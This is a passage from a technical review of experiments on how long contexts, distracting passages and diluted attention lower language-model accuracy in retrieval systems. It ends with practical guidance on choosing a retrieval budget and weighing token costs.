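Liu also reran the masking test from Du and colleagues. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, which replicates the original result. But masking lowered accuracy much more in the secret-code task, where visible filler was harmless. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with the same filler masked. In the main comparison, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points.

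Liu's explanation is that masking creates a kind of input that models never see in training, in which position numbers jump by thousands with no text in between. The results of Du and colleagues may reflect the same problem. Llama lost 12.3 points on GSM8K with essays in view and 19.6 with the filler masked. If masking only removed a distraction, it should not have made the loss larger.

Whitespace has a similar weakness. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with 4K tokens of each kind of filler. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace did the most harm, although Du and colleagues chose it because it seemed the least distracting filler. Long runs of spaces are probably rare in training data, so the drop may be due more to the unusual input than to its length.

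These results cast doubt on two of the controls but not on the losses with essays, which are ordinary text. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4K tokens, so the study does not show whether such text would lower accuracy at 30K. The secret-code results are also limited to a single synthetic task and very small models.

### Swapping real passages at a fixed length

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison more realistic by using natural passages. It gave two small models a 50-word snippet with the answer and 19 snippets without it. In one version, the 19 were the top results of the BM25 search method. The other version replaced 15 of them with passages that ranked far down the list. Both versions had about 1,500 tokens.

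| Prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer snippet alone | 52.5 | 0.704 | 51.5 | 0.683 |
| With 19 top-ranked snippets | 24.5 | 0.459 | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| With 4 top-ranked and 15 distant snippets | 30.5 | 0.516 | 26.5 | 0.455 |

The swap helped, so competing text does harm that length cannot explain. The gain was statistically significant on F1 for both models, but on exact match only for Phi-2. It was fairly small, recovering just under a quarter of the lost F1. The four top-ranked snippets still in the context may have caused much of the remaining loss, or the models may simply do worse with 20 snippets than with one. With 80-word snippets, Repantis and colleagues found almost no gain, but there the competing snippets had lowered Qwen's exact match by only 1.5 points.

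*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a similar experiment at 128K tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. The share of hard negatives (on-topic passages without the answer) was raised from zero to 100%, and accuracy dropped most over the first 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with a repeated sentence as the rest of the filler, that first tenth caused 58% of the total loss. But a tenth of 128K tokens is about 100 passages, which is more than many systems retrieve.

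A second experiment by Gao and colleagues gives better evidence that length itself does harm than the paper's own summary suggests. The experiment started with about 26K tokens of hard negatives and 105K tokens of random Wikipedia passages. The team then removed only random passages, so the amount of competing text stayed the same, and accuracy rose. As the context shrank to 47K tokens, accuracy rose about as much as in a parallel test that removed hard negatives.

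Their attention measurements make this surprising. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token from a hard negative added roughly 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of repeated filler. Unless random passages compete for attention far more strongly than a repeated sentence does, removing them should barely change the evidence's share of attention. Between 47K and 131K tokens, length seems to hurt these models in some way that competition for attention in the measured heads does not explain.

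### Whole documents

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on longer and more realistic inputs. It used 270 questions about long PDF documents and added two or four other documents, each 10 to 40 pages long, to each source. The added documents were either on a similar topic, with any that contained the answer removed, or ones the team had collected for unrelated questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with lengths converted at four characters per token.

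| Added documents | Median length, roughly | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29K | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two unrelated | 63K | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two similar | 70K | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four unrelated | 91K | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four similar | 96K | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

The effects are all small, with unrelated documents lowering scores by 1.7 points and similar ones by 3.1, averaged over the three models and both sizes. For GPT-5 mini, the difference between similar and unrelated documents was significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two sizes (p = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly declined, and with four documents it did slightly better when they were similar than when they were unrelated. The similar documents were 6 to 11% longer, and Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, so they describe the result as directional.

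This is probably the best guide to how a typical system would perform, because it uses real documents and current or nearly current models. Tripling the input with unrelated documents had little effect, and even similar documents lowered scores by at most about 6 points. But a document on the same topic usually doesn't contain a competing answer, so a collection with both last year's and this year's versions of the same report would be harder.

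### Removing the filler

Another way to separate the causes is to start with a long prompt and delete text. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi cut prompts to a quarter of their length in two ways. One simply removed the middle. The other kept every sentence needed for the answer and cut only the rest. On BABILong, which hides short facts in book text, the scores were:

| Model | Full prompt | Quarter length, middle removed | Quarter length, evidence kept |
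|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

Arjmandi scored the full prompts separately for each method, and the table gives the scores from the runs that kept the evidence. Removing the middle of the prompt left all the facts in place in fewer than 1% of cases, so that method's scores mostly reflect lost evidence. When the evidence was kept, shortening the prompts raised Haiku's and Sonnet's scores by 8 to 10 points and made no significant difference for Opus or GPT-5.5. The book text is unrelated to the facts, so the gains for the two smaller models are evidence that unrelated text does some harm.

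Opus's score of 0.725 leaves plenty of room for improvement, which weakens Arjmandi's explanation that its flat result reflects a ceiling. On questions that need one fact, Opus scored 1.00 both with no book text and in the 32K prompts. On questions that need two facts, it scored 0.90 with no book text but only 0.40 at 32K, and 0.35 when the 32K prompts were cut to a quarter of their length. Each of these scores comes from only 20 questions, but the drop from 0.90 is too large to be chance. The harm may already be complete by 8K tokens, which would fit the early losses that Du and colleagues found.

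### Finding a fact and reasoning from it

The difference between one-fact and two-fact questions helps reconcile the two sides. Liu's task needs a single lookup, and neutral filler barely reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance up to 32K tokens. Du and colleagues found large losses, but three of their four tasks need calculation, several lookups or a written program, and even the fourth, MMLU, requires the model to apply what it knows to the text.

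Tests of reasoning models point the same way. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed long unrelated text before olympiad maths problems. With a Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. With mathematical lemmas and proofs, the scores were almost the same (63.5% and 68.0%). The mathematical text, though closer to the problems, did about as much harm as Shakespeare, which is hard to explain by competition. The added text also roughly halved the length of the models' reasoning. That could be why they made more mistakes, although the experiment does not test it.

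Competing text also harms reasoning. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on maths problems was 87.8% with distractors that had little in common with the problem and 79.7% with similar ones. On analogy problems, accuracy was 52.3% with dissimilar distractors and 21.0% with similar ones. The number of distractors mattered mainly for smaller models. Increasing it from one to 50 lowered Qwen3-4B's maths score from 96.5% to 80.0%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 92.5% to 91.0%.

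Text that resembles the question seems to affect a model's reasoning differently from text that is merely long. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models reasoned for longer, and less accurately, as distractors became more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lead to longer output. The models apparently used the extra reasoning on passages they mistook for useful ones.

A question such as who played Mrs Warboys needs one lookup, so neutral text among the retrieved documents should do little harm. For questions that combine several documents, as many in FAB-Bench do, length itself and competing text are both plausible causes of harm.

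### Why retrieval brings in competing text

Researchers can choose neutral filler, but a retriever picks passages that resemble the question, so it tends to bring in text that looks like the evidence. *The Power of Noise* (2024) found that adding one high-ranking passage without the answer could lower accuracy by as much as 0.24, a quarter of the original score. The models it tested are now old.

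Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading irrelevant passages are. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage held no answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking had a higher distracting effect than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, raised the effect among the top five. They reason that an irrelevant passage must look very convincing if both the retriever and the reranker rank it highly.

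Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used the same measure on three question sets. With embedding-based retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one top-ten passage with a distracting effect above 0.8. Placing one such passage among five lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about 6 points. Better retrievers also brought in more misleading passages, as Jin and colleagues had found.

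Cuconasu and colleagues also found that low-ranked passages had a distracting effect close to zero. The most distracting passages are therefore usually already in a prompt of a few thousand tokens, and the chunks that a larger budget adds should be closer to neutral filler. This makes competing text a less plausible explanation for a decline that begins only at 32K. Much depends on the documents, though. The sixtieth chunk may have little to do with the question in a general collection such as Wikipedia, but in a collection of chip patents and process papers like the one behind FAB-Bench, it may well describe a similar process with different numbers, as in the etching question.

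## Does sharpening attention restore the answers?

In Liu's trials, models tended to answer wrongly when the evidence got little attention, but some other problem may have caused both. A better test is to change the attention and see whether the answers change too. Researchers have done this by multiplying attention scores, blocking some tokens from getting any weight, and updating the model itself. Answers usually improved, in some cases from almost none correct to nearly all. The gains were largest in models running far beyond their training lengths. Within their supported lengths, the gains were smaller, and accuracy still fell as the text grew.

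### Multiplying the scores

The cleanest experiment changes neither the trained weights nor the prompts. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 345 million parameters on 8K-token sequences, then tested them on longer ones with three synthetic tasks from RULER: finding one hidden fact, finding facts among several keys, and following a variable through a chain of statements.

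They tracked how widely each head spreads its attention with a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and $\ln n$ when the weight is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In a model with ordinary attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K. That is like going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,180.

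Hu and colleagues then multiplied the queries beyond position 8,192 by

$$1 + 0.1 \ln \frac{n}{8192}$$

where $n$ is the query's position. This multiplies all of that query's attention scores, and widens the gaps between them, by the same factor, which is 1.14 at 32K. By the formula for one evidence token, a context four times longer requires a margin that is 1.39 higher, and multiplying a margin of 10 by 1.14 adds about that much. For a head with that margin, the multiplier should therefore cancel out the added text.

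Each pair in the table gives the result without the multiplier, then with it. The drift is the average change in entropy from its value at 8K, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Length | Entropy drift | One fact | Several keys | Variable chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | – | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| 16K | 0.71 / 0.36 | 99 / 100 | 92 / 98 | 17 / 19 |
| 32K | 1.66 / 0.85 | 75 / 100 | 4 / 97 | 5 / 18 |
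| 64K | 2.64 / 1.31 | 1 / 100 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 21 |
| 128K | – | 0 / 98 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 6 |

The multiplier halved the drift and, at 32K, raised accuracy on the several-keys task from 4% to 97%. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that thinly spread attention caused those failures. Accuracy on the variable-chain task, which requires combining statements, hardly recovered. It had dropped from 54% to 17% at 16K, and the multiplier raised it by only two points there.

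The models are tiny, and 5% of their training samples were RULER-style tasks. The scoring was also lenient, because the model was given the correct earlier tokens of the answer when predicting each next one.

In the same study, steady entropy didn't guarantee good answers. Native Sparse Attention, which attends closely to only a fixed number of text blocks, had a small entropy drift of 0.22 at 32K, but its accuracy at finding one fact fell from 89% at 8K to 25% at 32K. The block containing the evidence ranked first in at least one layer for 29% of prompts at 8K and only 6% at 32K, so attention was still concentrated but often on the wrong text. HiLS, another sparse design with a fixed number of blocks, kept ranking the right block first and was still 99% accurate at 512K.

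Position encoding separately causes failures on inputs longer than those in training. With rotary encoding (RoPE), both models that Hu and colleagues tested scored zero on all three tasks at 16K. YaRN, an adjustment that slows the rotations and multiplies the attention scores, brought the model with ordinary attention back to 99% on the one-fact task and 93% on the task with several keys.

*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) reports another intervention on trained models. Changing how quickly attention fades with distance changed how well the models predicted long texts. According to the paper, the experiment cannot separate the effect of distant attention from that of other changes, such as a change in entropy.

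### Finding one document among ten thousand

Gollapudi and colleagues tested remedies on real search queries. Their model, built on Qwen3-0.6B, reads a collection of documents, each with a random four-digit code, and answers a query by writing the code of the right document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens).

One remedy, length-aware softmax, multiplies the attention scores by Nakanishi's factor, which here grows with the number of documents. This required training a second model. The other remedy, a form of sparse attention, used the original model. Layer 16 ranks all the documents by their attention scores, and the later layers attend only to the top 256.

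The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO search queries for which each system picked the right document. For comparison, it includes a dense retriever (one that uses an embedding model) and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training for the task. The evidence share is the right document's median share of attention in six heads that locate it.

| Documents | Dense retriever | Gemini 3 Flash | Original model | Its evidence share | Length-aware softmax | Its evidence share | Top 256 only |
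|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 82.3% | 95.5 | 91.5% | 96.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 47.8% | 74.5 | 62.5% | 74.5 |
| 2,500 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 43.8 | 10.2% | 49.8 | 14.2% | 50.7 |
| 5,000 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 1.8% | 33.8 | 5.7% | 38.2 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 16.5 | 1.9% | 18.8 |

Both remedies closed most of the gap between the original model and the dense retriever. On HotpotQA, the shortlist raised the score at 10,000 documents from 0.5 to 78.5, compared with 79.5 for the dense retriever. In the same paper, adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, as a kind of artificial sink, reached only 2.5 on MS MARCO at 10,000 documents.

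The evidence share also predicts the score fairly well across the two models. The original scored 18.8 with a share of 1.8% at 5,000 documents, and the length-aware version scored 16.5 with a share of 1.9% at 10,000. This is consistent with attention driving the answers, though a model that is worse at recognizing the right document would also give it less attention.

The remedies do not bring the score back to 95, and attention dilution is probably not the reason. The full collection holds the right documents for 400 queries plus 24 close lookalikes for each query. The 500-document version holds all the right documents and 100 others chosen at random, so most queries face none of their own lookalikes. Longer contexts therefore also contain more competing text. The dense retriever compares the query with each document separately, so added documents cannot dilute its attention, but its score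 still fell from 95.5 to 20.2.

Gollapudi and colleagues cite Gemini's decline as a sign that the collapse is not specific to their model. But Gemini stayed within 4 points of the dense retriever at every size, so the growing difficulty of the task could explain nearly all of its decline.

With 10,000 documents, the shortlist of 256 included the right one for 96% of queries, and the later layers attended to as many documents as in training. The model still chose correctly only 18.8% of the time. On this test, then, attention spread over too many documents accounts for the drop in accuracy from about 20% to zero, and the drop from 95% to 20% has more to do with lookalike documents.

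Length also explains less than half of the fall in the evidence share. In the six heads, the log-odds of attention on the right document fell by 7.94 as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. The 20-fold increase in size accounts for $\ln 20$, or 3.00, of that fall. The remaining 4.94 came from a shrinking margin between the right document's scores and those of the other documents.

The remedies changed more than the spread of attention. The shortlist removes competing text as well as shortening the input, and the length-aware model had its own training run. On LIMIT, a test with queries such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?", the length-aware model scored 50.1% with only 46 documents, against 35.4% for the original, so it was a better retriever even without a long input. Combining the remedies gave 13.5% on LIMIT at 10,000 documents, against 2.9% for the dense retriever. On OBLIQ,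 where queries are linked to documents indirectly, all the versions scored below 1%, and the dense retriever did little better.

### Weights of exactly zero

Length-aware softmax still gives every token some weight. Entmax, the alternative that Vasylenko and colleagues tested, sets low-scoring tokens to zero. In the version they used, the weight of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \left[\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}s_i - \tau\right)\right]^2$$

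where $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, entmax gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. If 1,000 more tokens with a score of 0 join the prompt, the first token's entmax weight stays at 0.83, while its softmax weight falls from 0.67 to 0.007.

Models with 420 million parameters, each using a different kind of attention, were trained from scratch on 2K-token texts and then tested on finding hidden facts in longer texts. Adaptive entmax also multiplies the attention scores by a length-dependent factor that each head learns separately. The table gives accuracy in percent on an easy and a hard version of the task.

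| Attention | Easy, 2K | Easy, 8K | Easy, 16K | Hard, 2K | Hard, 4K | Hard, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Length-aware softmax | 99.8 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 99.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive entmax | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Zero weights alone are not enough, since plain entmax failed almost as badly as softmax on the easy task at 16K. The improvement there came from the multiplier. Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that scores spread out as tokens are added, so a fixed threshold becomes too strict on long inputs and entmax may give zero weight to relevant tokens. Even adaptive entmax lost three-quarters of its accuracy on the hard task at four times the training length.

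The study also tested the same models on predicting 16K tokens of text from PubMed articles. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 18.2 with softmax, 13.0 with entmax and 12.9 with adaptive entmax. Plain entmax did nearly as well as adaptive entmax, although it could barely find a hidden fact at that length. Better text prediction is therefore weak evidence for better answers, and the study didn't test question answering on long documents. Each model was also trained entirely with its own kind of attention, so the models differ in their weights as well as their attention functions.

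### Updating the model on its own prompt

Retrieval systems mostly use readers at context lengths the models already support, so experiments in that range are more relevant. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) briefly train a model on each prompt before it answers. The model reads the prompt once and stores every token's keys and values. It then takes 32 small training steps, each training it to predict the next token throughout a random 128-token stretch of the prompt. These steps change only the weights that produce queries, and the model then answers with the updated queries.

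The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on two tasks: finding a one-line bug in a code repository and finding the one faulty entry in a bank transaction log. The table compares the method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The evidence share here is averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task and tokens | Reasoning: share | Reasoning: accuracy | Updated queries: share | Updated queries: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
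| Bank log, 512 | 0.46 | 36.0 | 0.42 | 28.0 |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 0.41 | 14.4 |
| Bank log, 5,120 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 10.0 |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8.4 |
| Code, 512 | 0.64 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 45.7 |
| Code, 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6 | 0.51 | 41.6 |
| Code, 7,450 | 0.26 | 17.2 | 0.42 | 28.0 |
| Code, 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0 | 0.35 | 20.2 |

In every prompt beyond 512 tokens, the update raised both the evidence share and accuracy, but it did not restore accuracy to its level in short prompts. The clearest example is the bank log, where the share barely moved between 512 and 2,536 tokens (0.42 to 0.41) while accuracy halved. The model has more transactions to check in a longer log, even if it attends to the faulty entry just as much. The shares deserve some caution, because an average of 0.64 over all heads is surprisingly high for a single line of code, given how much attention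 usually goes to sinks.

The gains extend to real documents. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts and code, Qwen3-8B averaged 32.3% when it answered directly, 42.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 48.8% with updated queries. Bansal and colleagues gave the reasoning runs about as much computation as the updates. On questions that span several documents, the closest case to retrieved context, the scores were 32%, 34% and 50%. Most summarization tasks improved little or not at all. The researchers didn't measure attention on any of these tests, so the evidence linking better attention to better answers comes only from the two synthetic tasks.

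The method can act only through attention, because queries have no other role in the model, but it doesn't necessarily work by putting more attention on the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove that an update raises the evidence's margin if the training rewards attention to the evidence. In practice, the training rewards predicting the prompt's next token, without information about which tokens are the evidence. The updates may also help by adapting the model to the kind of text in the prompt. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each dataset on part of its validation data, which may have helped their method against the untuned baselines.

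### Training a model to attend to content

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FocuSFT* that when a model trains on long sequences, sinks take so much attention that the model learns little about using the content. Each step of their method starts with two quick updates that adjust small temporary adapters to the training example. These adapters sit in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. The method then makes an ordinary training update with the adapters in place and discards the adapters afterward. During training, prompt tokens can also attend to later tokens, so the first token is no longer the only one that all the others can attend to.

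The FocuSFT experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 3,000 agent conversations of up to 4K tokens. On one 4,096-token training example, the first five tokens received 30.1% of the attention after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.06% after FocuSFT. The prompt's content received 13.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% after FocuSFT. The next table gives accuracy on BABILong, with each half of the method tested separately.

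| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary adapters only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The adapters account for most of the gain. Two-way attention, which Pei and colleagues credit with removing the sink, lowered accuracy when used alone. They report attention measurements only for ordinary fine-tuning and for the full method, so it is unclear whether the adapters changed attention. The measurement also seems to come from the training setup with two-way attention. The model answers test questions with the usual one-way attention, which may look different.

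The full FocuSFT method is more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at every length, but its accuracy falls at least as steeply as context grows. It lost 41.6 points between 4K and 32K, against 37.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage was largest at 4K, but should have grown with length if FocuSFT had removed the harm from longer contexts. The method may instead have made the model better at reasoning over facts in general, which would fit the results by task. At 16K, accuracy on questions about the order of events rose from 37% to 67%, while accuracy on single-fact questions fell from 57% to 52%.

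The gains on more realistic tests were small. On four sets of questions about documents of roughly 8K tokens, the average F1 score rose from 15.0 to 17.4, with most of the improvement on MultifieldQA.

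## How much retrieved text should a system supply?

Developers who use a commercial model cannot adjust its attention, but they can choose which text to supply and how much. The best amount depends on the retriever, the model and the questions, so one copied from a published benchmark can be far off. A team can find its own best amount by testing several on a few hundred real questions, paired with the passages that answer them.

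### Finding the budget

1. Measure recall at each candidate budget, for example 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K tokens. Measure it on the finished prompt, after packing.
2. Measure accuracy with the evidence guaranteed present. At each budget, put the answering passages where the system normally puts its top results, and fill the rest with whatever the retriever returns.
3. Run the real system at the same budgets. Keep the instructions and the answer limit the same, leave room for any hidden reasoning, and run each setting several times.
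4. Choose the smallest budget whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the best.

The prompt check in step 1 can expose simple faults. An earlier version of *post-graph-rag* (2026), a retrieval engine built on a PostgreSQL database, had a budget of 4,000 tokens and stopped adding passages at the first one that did not fit. The model answered that it had no information, although the engine had retrieved passages with the answer. The developers discarded three other explanations before finding the fault, and they now advise logging how many retrieved characters reach the prompt. Searching the prompt for the exact answer works only for short answers. For longer ones, Bala measures the largest share of the reference answer's words that appear close together.

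Steps 1 and 2 together suggest what to change:

| Recall as the budget grows | Accuracy with the evidence present | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat | Raise the budget, or improve the retriever |
| Rising | Falling | Rerank, or spread the work over several calls |
| Flat | Flat | Take the smallest budget on the plateau |
| Flat | Falling | Cut the budget |

Step 4 needs some statistics. Every budget gets the same questions, so only those whose verdict changes tell us anything. If $n_+$ of $n$ questions are right only with the larger budget and $n_-$ only with the smaller, the difference in accuracy is $(n_+ - n_-)/n$, and its standard error is roughly

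$$\frac{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}}{n}$$

If 20 of 200 verdicts change, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a real loss of 4 points could easily go unnoticed, and step 4 would pick a budget that is too small. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and choose the smallest budget whose confidence interval rules out a larger loss. With few questions, this rule tends to select too much text, which is usually the less harmful mistake. Repeated runs don't make up for a small set of questions.

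### The price of 8K and 32K

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's most capable model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists the smaller GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. The table gives the cost of one question with a 500-token answer.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 8K of context | $0.080 | $0.016 |
| 32K of context | $0.320 | $0.064 |
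| Answer | $0.025 | $0.005 |
| Total with 8K | $0.105 | $0.021 |
| Total with 32K | $0.345 | $0.069 |

Over 100,000 questions, the larger budget costs $24,000 more with Astra and $4,800 more with Sol. If it raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, the system answers 2,000 more questions correctly, at $12 each with Astra and $2.40 each with Sol. That may be cheap for legal search but far too expensive for a shopping assistant. Sol with 32K also costs less than Astra with 8K, so it makes sense to test a range of budgets on more than one model.

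OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for cached text, meaning text that repeats the start of a recent prompt. Retrieved passages change with each question, so they seldom qualify for the discount.

### When whole documents fit

If the entire collection fits in the context window, the system can skip retrieval. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared this approach with retrieval on 162 questions about three workshop machines. The manuals came to about 248,000 tokens, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered the questions. With all the manuals in the prompt, 73.1% of answers were correct, compared with 65.4% when an embedding model retrieved about 8,400 tokens. In 52 cases only the full prompt led to a correct answer, and in 27 only retrieval did, a significant difference. Response times were about the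 same.

The full prompt cost 26 times as much, $0.118 per question against $0.0045, and each extra right answer cost about $1.50. These figures assume full price for the manuals every time, but the manuals appeared in the same order in every prompt, so they could be cached. For questions that arrive close together, a tenfold caching discount would reduce the ratio to about three.

Missing evidence probably explains most of the gap, since adding 240,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text still improved the answers. But Hamilton and colleagues tried only one retrieval budget, and retrieving 32,000 tokens might have closed much of the gap for far less money. They suggest using retrieval by default and supplying the full manuals when the system has low confidence or a question needs several passages.

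### The case against very long prompts

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *You don't need long context*. They stored long documents as files and had the model search them with ordinary text commands, reading a few thousand characters at a time. When the conversation neared a limit between 16K and 48K tokens, the model wrote a summary and continued from it in a fresh conversation. The comparison system received the whole input. The table gives scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

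| Test | Context limit | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, limited | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 32K | 70.1 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| AA-LCR (document sets of about 100K tokens) | 16K | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LongBench v2 (mixed long texts) | 16K | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| FRAMES (Wikipedia search) | 16K | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |

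Questions in FRAMES combine information from two to 15 articles. Both versions searched for articles, but the full version kept everything it had read. The limited version scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than the full version across all the settings tested.

The searching models' gains on LOONG and AA-LCR may come from longer reasoning rather than shorter context. On LOONG, judging by the token totals, the searching models wrote an average of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per question, while the models given the full input wrote fewer than 250. On LongBench v2, where both wrote similar amounts, their scores were nearly equal. A fair test would let the full-input models reason for as long as the searching models.

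The cost savings also vary. At list prices, the LOONG run with Opus fell from $1,368 to $498, but the FRAMES run with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $207 to $272. Belcak and colleagues emphasize much larger savings, up to 233-fold, but these assume that providers charge less when the context limit is lower. Their measurements do support lower costs for companies that run their own models. On three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256K window as with a 16K window.

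They conclude that long contexts are unnecessary for the tasks they tested, but accept that other tasks may benefit. By contrast, Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that very long contexts could let models keep learning as they work. It reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year and that leading models use them much better than before.

The tests on manuals and files conflict more in their conclusions than in their results. The retriever in the manuals test apparently had only one attempt, so any text it missed never reached the model. The models in the Nvidia test could search again with other terms after seeing the first results, which makes a short context much less risky.

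### Several calls instead of one long prompt

A system that searches more than once divides its input tokens among several calls. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yue, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use the same total number of input tokens, summed over all calls. Standard retrieval puts more documents in one prompt. The second method adds worked examples, each with its own documents, question and answer. The third also splits the question into simpler ones and searches for each, up to five times. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, answered the questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers on two sets of questions that need several documents.

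| Total input tokens | MuSiQue, standard | MuSiQue, examples | MuSiQue, iterative | 2WikiMultiHopQA, standard | 2WikiMultiHopQA, examples | 2WikiMultiHopQA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 15.3 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 43.8 |
| 32K | 15.3 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 56.8 |
| 128K | 16.8 | 17.9 | 24.5 | 48.4 | 53.1 | 74.6 |
| 1M | – | 18.2 | 30.5 | – | 53.3 | 76.4 |
| 5M | – | – | 30.5 | – | – | 76.9 |

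On MuSiQue, answer quality with standard retrieval levelled off at around 10,000 tokens. Worked examples helped a little. Repeated searching helped a lot once the total reached 32,000 tokens, but at 16,000 it was the worst of the three methods, probably because the budget allowed too little text per step.

Each figure is the best result from many combinations of documents, examples and steps that fit within the limit. The curves cannot fall as the limit rises, because every combination that fits a lower limit also fits a higher one. Choosing the best combination on the test questions also overstates performance somewhat. When Yue and colleagues increased only the number of documents, performance peaked between 100 and 500 documents, although recall kept rising towards 100%.

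A second way to use several calls is to generate several answers. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that have several right answers or need a broad explanation. When a model received 24 passages at once and wrote one answer, that answer contained 25.3% of the correct items. When it instead worked through the same 24 passages in ranked order, writing one answer for every two passages, its 12 answers together contained 39.7%. Twelve answers all written from the same two passages contained only 25.7%, so the gain came from new evidence rather than repeated attempts.

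This measure, portfolio recall, counts an item if any of the 12 answers includes it. A user who wants one answer would need the 12 merged, and portfolio recall does not measure how well that would work. The 12 answers also took 17.5 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for one.

For single answers, adding passages helped up to 24 but not beyond. Going from two to 24 raised the share of correct items from 20.4% to 25.3%, and it added 33 points on HotpotQA, where each question draws on two paragraphs. A 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token window did no better with 48 or 96 passages (about 11K tokens) than with 24, and on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it did 3 points worse with 48.

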